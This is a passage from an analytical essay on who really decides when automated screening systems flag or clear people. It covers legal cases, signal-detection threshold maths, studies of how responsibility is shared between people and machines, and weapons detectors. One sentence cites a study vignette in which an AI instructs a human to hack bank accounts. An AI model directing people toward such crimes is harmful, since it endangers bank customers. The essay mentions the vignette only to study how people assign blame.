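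The officer at the screen can overrule the software's alarms but not its clearances. In an invented example, the software raises an alarm for 90 of every 100 dangerous bags, and officers send 81 of those 90 for a hand check. If the hand check never fails, the system stops 81 of the 100. More careful officers could raise this to 90 at most, because the other ten bags never reach them.

The officers are much more useful for harmless bags. If the software wrongly flags 200 of every 1,000, and officers clear nine-tenths of those from the image, only 20 need a hand check. Human review at this point therefore mostly saves time and spares passengers a search. Unlike review at a conventional X-ray belt, where an officer looks at every image, it can't catch anything the software has missed.

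This isn't necessarily an argument against automatic clearance. Officers who look at thousands of ordinary suitcases get tired, and a good machine may well miss less than they would. Governments also test these machines before airports may use them, so people have already decided how well a machine must detect threats. But no person forms a view about any particular suitcase that the software clears. Automatic clearance is probably the best example in screening for those who think a score can be a decision, because not even a clerk signs off on the result.

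### How often is "almost all"?

Alerts are a harder case for this view because a person responds to them. The Court of Justice gave no figure for how often people must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. Palmiotto thinks SCHUFA was clear-cut because the evidence showed that the bank had no real discretion, but expects the court's idea of a "determining role" to be harder to apply elsewhere.

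SyRI was a Dutch government system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud. Campaigners argued that sending a risk report about someone was already a decision under Article 22. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the district court in The Hague found in 2020 that a report significantly affected the person, although it had no legal effect. The judges left open whether it was an automated decision, because they could settle the case under the right to private life. A fraud report is more like a screening alert than a credit score is, because the report and the alert both call for someone to investigate. The case therefore supports the claim that a flag can significantly affect someone, but not the claim that a flag is a decision.

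Whether an alert is already a decision also depends on the outcome in question. If stadium guards search everyone the detector flags, the alert effectively settles who gets searched. But nearly all the people searched in the stadium example are harmless, and only about one in a hundred is kept out, so the alert can hardly be the decision about admission. The Metropolitan Police's deployments of early January 2026 fell in between, with a little under half of the alerts leading to an arrest.

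A bag search that lasts a minute probably isn't significant enough for Article 22, whereas being held by police for more than 20 minutes might be. (Police use comes under separate rules.)

Even when people almost always follow a score, their agreement doesn't show how many decisions the score changed. If a clerk refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, but would have refused 95 of them anyway after reading their files, three people were refused a loan because of the score. If another clerk refuses only 60 of 100, but would have refused just ten of them without the score, 50 people were refused because of it. The first clerk's score looks more like the decision if we count only how often each clerk follows the score, but the second clerk's score changed far more outcomes.

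The same problem arises in a nursery that sends home every child with a temperature of 38 degrees or more. The staff follow the thermometer every time, and they should. If a reading becomes a decision because people almost always follow it, then the thermometer decides which children go home, and few people would accept that.

A temperature differs from a credit score because the staff know what it is and why a fever matters. A parent who doubts the reading can use another thermometer, and an employee who sees that the child has just drunk hot tea can wait and measure again. OQ couldn't check her score because the formula was secret, and her bank couldn't have explained it. A temperature also describes the child being measured, while a credit score predicts one person's behaviour from that of others.

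So reliability and obedience are, on their own, poor tests of whether a score is a decision. The doctor would set aside a blood test result that plainly didn't fit the patient, which she can do only because she has something else to check it against. Judged by whether the person can check the result, a stadium alert is much less like a decision than OQ's credit score was, because the guard can open the bag. A clearance is closer to a decision, because it gives him nothing to check.

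A reliable thermometer can show that a child has a temperature of 38.1 degrees, but the decision also depends on the limit. Somebody at the nursery had to choose 38, just as somebody at the electricity company apparently chose 400.

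## The view that whoever sets the threshold decides

If the nursery lowered its limit from 38 degrees to 37.5, it would send more children home, even with the same thermometer and the same children. Somebody would have changed their mind about how many healthy children it's worth sending home to keep one sick child away from the others. People who think that whoever sets the threshold decides see this kind of choice as the real decision in screening, made in advance for everyone who will be screened.

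A score is evidence about a visitor, but whoever chooses the threshold has to judge how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Two people could agree about everything the detector measures and still disagree about that, because one minds queues more or fears an attack more.

The ADNEX model estimates the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) imagine dividing all of its estimates by 100. The model would rank the women in the same order, and a standard measure of how well it separates malignant from benign tumours wouldn't change. But doctors who kept to their old threshold would advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

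### What each mistake costs

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to distinguish signals from noise, gives a rule for when to raise an alert. Let p be the probability that a visitor carries a weapon, given the detector's reading. Let C_FA be the loss from a false alarm and C_miss the loss from a miss. For simplicity, assume that correct outcomes carry no loss.

If the system raises an alert, the visitor is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. An alert is worth raising when it costs no more than silence:

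(1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_miss

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise an alert at a probability of 1/10 or more. If a miss is 999 times as bad, it should raise one at 1/1,000 or more. The threshold depends only on how bad each error is, which engineering cannot determine.

Doctors already reason like this. According to Van Calster and colleagues, experts often recommend a threshold of 10 per cent for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced possible thresholds from 5 to 40 per cent. At 5 per cent, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and at 40 per cent, up to three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones. A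 woman with a 20 per cent estimated risk of malignancy could therefore get advanced surgery from one doctor and conservative surgery from another, even if both fully trusted the estimate.

A doctor can also take a patient's own preferences into account by asking her what she fears more. A stadium can't ask every visitor, so it applies the same trade-off to people who would happily queue for an hour and to people who would rather accept more risk.

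There is an equivalent version of the rule for cases where nobody knows p directly. Engineers can test how often a given reading comes from people with weapons and how often from people without. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio. To turn it into the odds that a particular visitor is armed, they also need the base rate, written here as π. The system should then raise an alert when:

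likelihood ratio ≥ (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π

Suppose that one visitor in 10,000 carries a weapon and the manager considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A reading then justifies a search if it is at least about ten times as common among armed visitors as among harmless ones. If one visitor in 1,000 carried a weapon, even an uninformative reading, equally common in both groups, would justify a search. Two managers with the same values should therefore choose different thresholds if weapons are more common at one venue than at the other.

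### Two settings at an invented stadium

In an invented example, 60,000 people come to a match and six of them carry weapons. The detector has two settings, and the high one is more sensitive, meaning it has a lower threshold.

| | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weapons caught | 60% | 95% |
| Share of harmless visitors flagged | 5% | 25% |
| Weapons found, on average | 3.6 | 5.7 |
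| Needless checks | about 3,000 | about 15,000 |

Moving from the low to the high setting finds 2.1 more weapons and adds about 12,000 needless checks, or about 5,700 for each extra weapon. The high setting's overall average is lower, at about 2,600 needless checks per weapon found, because it includes the 3.6 weapons that guards would have found on the low setting anyway.

The likelihood ratio gives the same figure. Readings that cause an alert only on the high setting come from 35 per cent of armed visitors and 20 per cent of harmless ones, so they are 1.75 times as common among the armed. With 9,999 harmless visitors for each armed one, the chance that someone with such a reading is carrying a weapon is roughly one in 5,700. In choosing the setting, the manager decides whether to search these people.

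If she knows these numbers and chooses the high setting, she is treating one avoided miss as worth at least 5,700 needless checks, and if she chooses the low setting, as worth fewer. She still makes this judgment if she leaves the detector alone, because it is already on one setting or the other.

Her budget may determine her choice. If each check takes one minute, the extra checks take 200 hours of guards' time. With the gates open for two hours before kick-off, she would need another hundred guards. The venue pays the guards, but harmless visitors lose the time and the whole crowd bears the risk of a missed weapon. A manager who considers only the venue's costs may well choose differently from one who also considers the visitors' time and the crowd's risk.

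The setting alone doesn't reveal the manager's values. If 60 visitors carried weapons instead of six, finding each extra weapon would take only about 570 needless checks. If six did, but guards found only half of the weapons they were sent to look for, it would take about 11,400. A manager who chooses the low setting may care a great deal about safety but believe that hardly anyone brings a weapon. A threshold therefore combines a value judgement with guesses about the facts, and those guesses can be wrong.

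### Leaving the choice to statistics

A technician might hope to avoid the value judgement by choosing the setting that performs best statistically. One common measure, the Youden index, adds the share of weapons caught to the share of harmless visitors cleared and subtracts one. The high setting scores 0.70 and the low setting 0.55, so she would choose the high one.

Van Calster and colleagues object that the index treats those two shares as equally important and implicitly puts the best threshold at the base rate. At the invented stadium, the base rate is one in 10,000. By the cost rule, a threshold that low makes sense only if a miss is as bad as 9,999 false alarms, and the technician may never have considered whether she believes that.

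Suppose she instead tries to maximise the share of visitors whom the system classifies correctly. A detector that never raised an alert would be right about 59,994 people out of 60,000, which beats both settings, because this measure gives a missed weapon the same weight as a needlessly opened laptop bag. So one respectable measure gives a miss the same weight as about 10,000 false alarms, while another gives it the same weight as one. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that doctors should define thresholds on medical rather than statistical grounds, and security staff should presumably set theirs on security grounds.

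### From front-line officials to system designers

If one person sets the trade-off for everyone, that person takes over part of the judgment that guards and officials used to exercise case by case. In public administration, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced a similar shift through the Dutch system of student grants in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*.

Student grant officials originally had great freedom. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed.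 Under a 1986 law, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis call an agency a screen-level bureaucracy when computers have the leading role in individual cases but officials still take some part. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles individual cases without them. Discretion then passes to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn the law into software, and who have to choose definitions and make vague terms precise. For example, the designers of the grants system built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that a court later rejected.

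The change had advantages, and Bovens and Zouridis thought it left hardly any room for an official's personal bias. They worried more about who checks the designers, since people who write software for thousands of cases in effect make rules. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) repeated that organisations which once employed masses of front-line officials are now better understood as system-level bureaucracies.

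A stadium gate only partly fits this history. It works like a screen-level bureaucracy when a visitor sets off an alert, because a guard still has to make a judgment, and like a system-level one when the detector clears the visitor. Bovens and Zouridis also limited their argument to large agencies that process routine cases under legal rules, and left open whether policing would change in the same way. A guard who meets people face to face is arguably closer to a police officer than to a grants clerk. The cases Bovens and Zouridis studied show that discretion can move from the front line to the designers, but not how much has moved at a stadium.

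### Programmers who change the rules

The Dutch designers had to interpret the law, and everyone involved could have known this. Citron's 2008 law-review article *Technological Due Process* describes American programmers who changed the law, mostly without meaning to.

Her main example is Colorado's computer system for welfare benefits. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied public health insurance to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another stopped food aid to people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations.

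Citron gives several reasons for this. Programmers rarely know much about welfare policy, and computer languages can't always express its nuances. Yes-or-no questions are also easier to code than rules that weigh several things at once. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food aid, but with six exceptions, some of which referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a later paper on the same problem, also attributes the wrong rules mostly to mistakes or inattention.

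Even the options in a menu can affect who gets help. In 2005 Florida required people to apply for benefits online and choose their status from a list. The list had no entry for a relative applying on behalf of a child, although state law allowed such applications. Staff couldn't override the omission because there was no other way to apply.

In Colorado, staff reviewed the computer's results before issuing them, but vast numbers of errors still got through. Staff also entered fictitious data to get the system to produce the right answer, and officials published almost 6,000 pages of such workarounds. The programmers had taken over much of the decision, but not all of it, since a determined official could still get around the programming.

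Most of these errors concerned rules, whereas a threshold is a single number that a venue may be able to change. So the Colorado case is better evidence about choices that programmers make earlier and that nobody at a venue can see than about thresholds.

### What counts as a weapon

Some of those choices concern the training labels, which amount to a list of what counts as a weapon. A gun is an easy case, but people can disagree about a pocketknife or an electrician's screwdriver. An alert on a pocketknife is correct if the list includes pocketknives and a false alarm if it doesn't. The 5 and 25 per cent in the stadium example therefore depend on a list that somebody wrote before anyone measured those figures.

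A manager can't fully repair a bad list by moving the threshold, because the software would still be comparing readings with the wrong things.

Labels matter more when a system looks for unusual people instead of objects. Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga (2026), in *Neurodiversity-Aware Multimodal Affective Computing for Neurodevelopmental Assessment*, discuss software that helps assess conditions such as autism from gaze, speech and movement. If developers train a model to separate diagnosed people from a comparison group, it may come to rely on how far someone differs from the comparison group. An unusual way of looking at faces could then count as a sign of a problem, whether or not it causes the person any difficulty. Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga don't object to training on group labels as such, and they tested no system. Still, the worry would carry over to cameras that look for suspicious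 behaviour, because whoever labels the training videos has to decide what normal behaviour is, though it applies much less to detecting guns.

### Does a speed limit convict anyone?

The most natural objection is that a general rule isn't a decision about a particular person. A council that sets a speed limit doesn't know who will break it, and nobody would say that the council convicted a driver who did. Similarly, the stadium manager chose a setting without knowing anything about the woman with the laptop.

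Dutch traffic law suggests when this objection works. Until 1990, as Bovens and Zouridis describe, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let her off with a warning. If she was fined and refused to pay, a prosecutor reviewed the case and could reduce the fine or drop the case. A driver who proved that a traffic sign had been missing might pay less. The new system replaced most of this with cameras, a central computer and fixed fines. A driver who was 15 kilometres an hour over the limit now owed the same amount whatever the circumstances, even if a sign had been missing. An official with the power to judge her case saw it only if she appealed.

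Before speed cameras, several people had to decide whether to punish a driver who broke the speed limit. After cameras were introduced, the limit, the camera and the table of fines determined the outcome of almost every case. If anyone decided that a particular driver should pay, it was the people who had chosen the limit, the cameras and the fines. So whether setting a rule amounts to deciding a case depends on how much is left for anyone to consider once the rule has been applied.

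By this test, the person who sets the threshold has a strong claim to have decided which visitors walk in unchecked. That person has a weaker claim to have decided what happens to visitors who trigger an alert, at least if the guard may wave them through, and a still weaker claim to have decided whom the stadium turns away.

A driver can read a speed limit sign and slow down, but the visitor doesn't know what score her bag will get, so the threshold can't guide what she does. She has also had no say in setting it. Citron explains that American law traditionally offers people one of two protections against government agencies. When an agency acts on facts about a particular person, that person may be entitled to a hearing. When it makes a rule for everyone, individual hearings would be impracticable, so it usually has to publish its proposal and consider the public's comments. A court drew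 this line early in the twentieth century in two cases about local taxes. Citron objects that software makes rules and applies them to individuals at the same time, often with neither protection.

If she is right, calling a threshold a mere rule doesn't make it harmless, because rules that bind thousands of people normally get public scrutiny. The argument has limits at a stadium gate, since a private venue doesn't owe its visitors a public consultation and has a fair security reason for not publishing exactly what its detector ignores. A school district or a police force would find it harder to explain why outsiders may not even discuss the trade-off.

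### Choosing without knowing

Another objection is that programmers often don't know the consequences of the system's mistakes. An engineer who picks a default setting may know nothing about a school's queues, its guards or its pupils' fear of violence. She may have chosen the value that did best in a test. Her choice doesn't seem to be a value judgement if she never weighed those consequences.

This objection is partly right. Her setting implies a weight for a miss relative to a false alarm, as the Youden index does, but nobody judged what that weight should be. By the standard of the Australian judges who required a mental process of reaching a conclusion, she decided nothing about how bad a miss is. Defenders of the view can still make the weaker claim that she determined the trade-off, even though nobody decided it. For the people being screened, this may be worse than a bad decision,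 since no one could explain the reasons for the trade-off.

Letting the venue choose the threshold doesn't necessarily help. To work out the figure of 5,700, the manager needed to know the base rate and how many weapons and harmless visitors each setting flags. A manager who sees only the labels "low" and "high" can change the number of searches by thousands without knowing how that affects the number of weapons found.

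Experience would show her the queues at every match, but she would learn of a missed weapon only if somebody used or showed it. On the low setting, the detector misses an average of 2.4 weapons per match. She could search some cleared visitors at random, but guards would have to search about 24,000 of them, on average, to find one missed weapon. Testing the detector with known objects is far more practical, though it can't show how many visitors are armed.

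Banks face a similar problem with fraud software, which may approve payments with low scores, block those with high scores and send the rest to an analyst. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) argues that a good ranking of payments doesn't by itself justify letting software act on it. He proposes checking a random sample of payments, including those that the software would handle alone, and automating only where recent checks support it. The bank sets separate limits for wrongly approved and wrongly blocked payments, so the value judgement is at least written down. But the checks use up analysts' time that automation was supposed to save. Deng tested the idea on existing data with simulated checks, not in a working bank.

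When people do adjust a system, they tend to respond to the mistakes they hear about. Citron's example is the American "No Fly" list, which software compares with passengers' names. More than half of the tens of thousands of matches sent for expert review between 2003 and January 2006 concerned the wrong person. She argues that officials might well study and fix the software if a terrorist got onto a plane, but that probably nobody asks whether it flags too many people when it matches a four-year-old boy. Correcting the software only after it misses someone would gradually produce more false alarms.

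At a stadium the pressure could easily run the other way. Needless searches annoy thousands of people at every match, while most missed weapons presumably go unnoticed. A manager who responds to complaints would drift towards the low setting, and might never realise that she had given less weight to missed weapons.

She can also choose only among the trade-offs her detector offers. Suppose a better model caught 95 per cent of weapons while flagging only 5 per cent of harmless visitors. Guards would find 5.7 weapons with about 3,000 needless checks, and she would have little reason to consider either of the old settings. The engineers who built the model would have spared visitors 12,000 searches without deciding how much a missed weapon matters.

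## The view that authority is shared and can be measured

At the invented stadium, the high setting finds 5.7 weapons per match only if the guards search everyone the detector flags. If they fall behind and search half of those people, picked at random, the result depends on the manager's choice and theirs:

| | Guards search everyone flagged | Guards search half, at random |
|---|---|---|
| Low setting | 3.6 weapons, about 3,000 needless checks | 1.8 weapons, about 1,500 needless checks |
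| High setting | 5.7 weapons, about 15,000 needless checks | 2.85 weapons, about 7,500 needless checks |

Suppose the manager switches from the low setting to the high one, and guards who used to search everyone flagged respond to the extra alerts by searching half. The detector flags more weapons, but the guards find 2.85 instead of 3.6 and make more than twice as many needless checks. They would have to search about 63 per cent of the people flagged to find as many weapons as before.

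People who think that authority is shared conclude from cases like this that deciding is a matter of degree. Dividing the credit is hard, though, because each side's share depends on who changes first. Moving from the low setting with half the searches to the high setting with all of them finds 3.9 more weapons. If the manager raises the setting first, her change adds 1.05 and the guards' adds 2.85. If the guards change first, they add 1.8 and she adds 2.1. Averaging the two orders gives her about 1.6 and them about 2.3. This seems fair, but averaging is a convention, and no one could observe that split at the gate.

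### Two thresholds

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse automated factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where a human operator works alongside an automatic monitor that makes preprogrammed decisions about a process. They treated the alarm and the operator as two detectors in one system, each with a threshold. The operator's threshold is how much evidence of their own they need before they act.

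The guard's best threshold follows from the same likelihood-ratio rule as the detector's, except that the base rate is replaced by q, the chance that this visitor is armed given what the detector did. He should search her when:

likelihood ratio of his own evidence ≥ (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − q) / q

Suppose the operator and the manager both consider a miss 1,000 times as bad as a needless search. On the low setting, the detector flags about 833 harmless visitors for each armed one, so the operator should search a flagged visitor if what he sees is at least 0.83 times as common among armed visitors as among harmless ones. Evidence that points neither way has a ratio of 1, so he should search even if he notices nothing unusual. On the high setting, the detector flags about 2,630 harmless visitors for each armed one, and his threshold rises to 2.6. If he can't tell anything by looking, he should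 then search nobody, and the screening finds no weapons.

Real guards don't do this calculation, but it shows how tuning the alarm alone can make the guard and the alarm perform worse together, even if the guard is diligent. The extra alerts are mostly false, and if the tablet shows every alert in the same way, the guard can't tell them apart from the alerts he would have had before.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) found a similar effect in a laboratory game about quality control. Students at Tel Aviv University saw rectangles on a screen and had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed an alarm's classification of each item. Thirty students used two alarms that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones but had different thresholds. The alarm with a balanced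 threshold caught 87 per cent of defects and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of intact items. The one with a lower threshold caught 99.6 per cent of defects and wrongly flagged 65 per cent of intact items.

The students distinguished the items much less well with the jumpy alarm than with the balanced one, although an engineer who counted only misses would prefer the jumpy one. On a scale called d′, where 0 means no ability to tell the two kinds apart, student and alarm together scored 2.0 with the balanced alarm and 1.0 with the jumpy one. The experimenters had set the students' unaided ability at 1.0, so the jumpy alarm added roughly nothing. If the students had used the alarms perfectly, they would have scored 1.4 with the jumpy alarm and 2.3 with the balanced one.

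The game's scoring made passing a defect only moderately worse than rejecting an intact item. A factory where passing a defect was much worse might reasonably choose the sensitive alarm. The experiment therefore shows that the value of a sensitive alarm depends on the person using it, not that sensitive alarms are bad.

### A number for the guard's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate how much of an outcome comes from the human. The calculation is based on how well someone who knew only the system's output could predict what the operator does. Their main example is autonomous weapons, but the method works for any alarm.

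The model measures uncertainty by entropy. For a choice between searching and not searching, where p is the probability of a search, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 0 if the choice is certain and 1 if it is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Let X be the guard's action and Y the detector's output. His share is the uncertainty about his action that remains once the output is known, divided by the total uncertainty about his action:

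human share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

A guard who searches everyone flagged and nobody else has a share of 0, because the tablet predicts everything he does.

Suppose that the detector flags 25 per cent of visitors and the guard searches a random half of those flagged and nobody else. His action has an entropy of 1 for flagged visitors and 0 for the rest, which averages 0.25 across all visitors. He searches 12.5 per cent of visitors, so the total entropy of his action is 0.54. His share of the authority is 0.25 / 0.54, or about 46 per cent.

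If the manager switches to the low setting, where the detector flags about 5 per cent of visitors, his share falls by a third, to about 30 per cent, even though he treats flagged visitors exactly as before.

Douer and Meyer also calculated what the operator's share should be if he is rational and has some evidence of his own. In their example, it falls below 20 per cent once the system is more than twice as good as he is at telling targets from harmless objects, and nears zero once it is three times as good. This assumes that the operator and the designers want the same trade-off between errors. If they disagree strongly about how bad each kind of error is, the operator should rely less on the system, and his share rises even if the system distinguishes targets from harmless objects much better than he does.

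The model assigns the same share of authority whether a system waits for approval or goes ahead unless someone stops it. A turnstile that stays locked until the guard presses a button counts the same as one that opens unless he presses it, as long as he lets the same people through. But the model ignores time, and a guard with a long queue may not press the button, so whom he lets through may depend on the design.

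### Calculated, observed and felt shares

Douer and Meyer used the quality-control game to compare the calculated share with what people did and what they felt they had contributed. In the larger experiment, half of the 60 students saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart and half saw easier ones. Each student played 100 rounds with a weak alarm and 100 with a good one, and the first 50 of each were mainly for practice. In the smaller experiment, 30 students saw the hard rectangles and used the balanced and jumpy alarms.

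| Student's own ability | Alarm | Calculated share | Observed share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (smaller experiment) | Good, balanced | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (smaller experiment) | Good, jumpy | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The three measures rise and fall together. Across the six conditions, the correlation between calculated and observed shares was 0.98, and between observed shares and felt contribution 0.94. These correlations rest on only six averages, but the jumpy alarm is a fairly demanding test, because the model correctly predicted that students would rely much less on it even though it was better at detection than they were.

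The gap between students' ideal and observed share of the decision was largest when weak students had a good alarm. They should have left nearly everything to it, but their observed share was 46 per cent. The students and the alarm together scored 2.0 on d′, while the alarm alone would have scored 2.3, so the students would have done better by following it. Their high share made the results worse here, which matters to anyone who wants a high human share as proof that people are really in charge.

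"Felt contribution" comes from three questions about how much students had relied on the alarm and whether they could have managed without it. It doesn't measure guilt or a sense of duty. The ratings also depended more on how good students thought the alarm was than on how much they had actually contributed.

The model probably looks better in the game than it would at a stadium gate. In the game, forty per cent of the items were defective and students learned after every round whether they had been right, neither of which is true at a gate.

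### The guard with a coin

The guard who searched half the flagged visitors at random got a share of 46 per cent without using any judgement. A colleague who questioned each of them and searched the half whose answers didn't convince him would get the same share. A guard who ignored the tablet and tossed a coin to decide whether to search each visitor would get 100 per cent.

The model produces these results because it assumes no random noise in the combined system, so any variation that the output can't explain counts as the person's contribution. When Douer and Meyer calculate a share, they also assume a rational operator, who presumably wouldn't decide at random. But observed shares come from real people, and carelessness raises them too. The students' observed share exceeded the calculated one in five of the six conditions. Douer and Meyer attribute the large gaps to students overrating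 their own ability. The cut-offs the students used fit that explanation, but inconsistent clicking would also raise the observed share.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two measures of a person's responsibility for a single past event. The first compares the evidence the person gathered with the evidence the system supplied. In their example, a system's alert implies a 72 per cent chance that something is a real signal, while the person's own observation implies 1 per cent. Combining the two properly gives 8 per cent, which is much closer to the person's estimate, so the person gets 79 per cent of the credit for the information. The second measure rates how reasonable the person's action was, given the combined estimate. The person dismisses the alert, and although the alert turns out to be correct, the dismissal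 gets the top rating because it was the sensible choice at the time.

Neither measure reliably shows that the guard decided by tossing a coin. The information measure rests on the assumption that he combined the evidence correctly, so what he saw counts toward his score even if he ignored it. The reasonableness measure depends only on what he did, so he gets a perfect score whenever the coin happens to land the right way. Over hundreds of visitors, the bad tosses would at least lower his average.

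A more direct repair would count only the variation that the guard's own evidence explains. If E is what he saw and heard, his share becomes:

(H(X | Y) − H(X | Y, E)) / H(X)

The coin-tosser now gets 0, because knowing what he saw doesn't help predict what he did. The colleague who asks questions keeps his 46 per cent if his answers-based rule is consistent, but so does a guard who searches flagged visitors only if they have dark skin. The guard is responding to something he saw, but skin colour isn't a good reason for a search, and no formula based on entropy can measure whether a reason is good.

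We also learn little from the repaired share about a guard who always follows the alert. If someone left a steel barrier beside the detector and it started flagging everyone, one guard might notice and stop searching people, while another might carry on until the end of the shift. If the barrier had never been left there, both would have had a share of 0. The same problem arises with the doctor who follows nearly every blood test but would overrule one that plainly didn't fit her patient.

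Variation is a good measure of how well the tablet predicts searches. Sensitivity to reasons seems more relevant to decision authority, since it would be odd to credit a guard with almost half the authority over searches he decided by tossing a coin. But sensitivity to reasons is much harder to measure, because it depends on what the guard would do in situations that may never arise. A venue could stage some of them, for example by sending through a volunteer whose alert has an obvious innocent explanation.

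### A tank of milk

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, an operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors wrongly indicates that a full tank is empty, and if the operator believes it and flushes the tank, the milk is ruined.

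These alerts are right about 99.975 per cent of the time. Operators thought they could judge correctly from memory whether a tank was empty about 90 per cent of the time. If an alert reports that a tank is empty but the operator believes it is full, there is still a 99.8 per cent chance that it is empty. Climbing up to check costs about 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a full tank costs about 5,040. The operator should therefore always press the button without checking, which gives him a share of 0 in the decision.

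The researchers gave five employees a story in which an operator flushes a tank that his supervisor had filled half an hour earlier, wasting about 2,000 litres. The control-room operator among them thought the man in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor in the group held the man fully responsible, and the other three largely agreed. The researchers compare this to a familiar error in which observers blame the person and overlook the situation.

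Five people in one factory are too few to establish a pattern, and the supervisor had a point when he said the operator could have called him. The calculation allowed only two options, flushing the tank or spending 15 minutes on an inspection. For an operator who suspects that the tank is full, flushing carries an expected loss of about 11 shekels, so a phone call would have been worth making if it cost less than that and settled the matter. An operator who called whenever he was suspicious would no longer have a share of 0. The model's result therefore depends on which options someone lists for the operator.

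Asking people who was responsible may also measure something other than contribution. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) included a story in which an AI tells a human to make money by hacking bank accounts and the human does it. Although the AI gave the orders, participants judged the human as more causal and blameworthy.

### Finding the manager's share

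The entropy measure divides an outcome between the operator and the system, and counts everyone else as part of the system. If the manager orders guards to search everyone flagged, and they obey, the measure assigns 0 to the guards and everything to the system, although the manager wrote the rule. The system's share also includes the effect of the programmers' labels and, above all, of what visitors have in their bags, which mostly determines whom the tablet flags. So the 54 per cent left over in the coin example isn't anyone's share of authority.

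*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) counts someone as responsible for an outcome if they had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. This test can include any number of people. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) applies a similar test to decisions with several steps, counting a person as responsible if at any point they had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did.

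By this test, the guard with a share of 0 is responsible for every search he makes, because he could have waved each visitor through. The manager isn't responsible for any of them, because the guard could have searched the same people on the low setting. The test tends to assign responsibility to whoever acts last. It would even make the guard responsible for a weapon in an unflagged bag if he was free to search the bag and would have found the weapon, although nothing suggested he should look.

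Another measure might better capture the manager's share of responsibility. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) studies people and machines that move around each other, and measures responsibility by how far one party reduces the actions open to another. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the idea to groups. Nobody seems to have designed the measure for checkpoints, but a manager's rule that guards must search everyone flagged reduces the guards' options from two to one.

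The manager's influence on the results is easier to measure by experiment. A venue could alternate between the two settings at similar matches, keep the guards' instructions the same, and count the searches and the weapons found. A difference in the number of searches would be clear after a match or two, but a difference in the number of weapons found would take much longer to detect because there are only a handful at each match.

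## Who sets the threshold in practice

Nobody seems to have run that experiment at a stadium, but two deployers have changed a setting, and some figures are available for both cases. In 2022 officials at an American school made their weapons detector more sensitive after a stabbing. In 2024 British police chiefs raised the threshold for a face-search system, then lowered it within weeks. If whoever sets the threshold decides, we should be able to say who that was in each case, how far they could move it and what they knew at the time.

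### Evolv's ladder of settings

A venue that uses Evolv Express chooses its sensitivity from a few settings. In *Why We Believe Evolv Express Is Not Actually Intelligent*, IPVM, a publication that tests security equipment and has criticised Evolv for years, describes a slider labelled with letters, starting at A, to which Evolv later added G. IPVM argues that the slider is ordinary tuning and says it could do the same with conventional metal detectors. Evolv replied that it uses an AI-trained algorithm to optimise detection, but declined to say more about it.

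Evolv decides how many settings its detector has and what each one does. The venue chooses a setting and decides how many guards to hire. A manager who wants a trade-off that none of the settings offers has to either wait for Evolv to add it or buy a different detector.

She can follow alert rates and trends in Evolv's online portal, but like the manager of the invented stadium, she can't see how many weapons the detector missed.

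Evolv's public claims have become more modest. IPVM quotes the company telling investors in 2021 that Express "only alerts" when someone has a weapon. In July 2026 Evolv said on its website that it distinguishes weapons from "many common everyday items", that the speed of screening depends on the venue's sensitivity setting, and that no security product stops every threat. It also advised buyers to arrange independent tests. A buyer can tell from this that there is a trade-off, but not how large it is.

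### A school turns up the sensitivity

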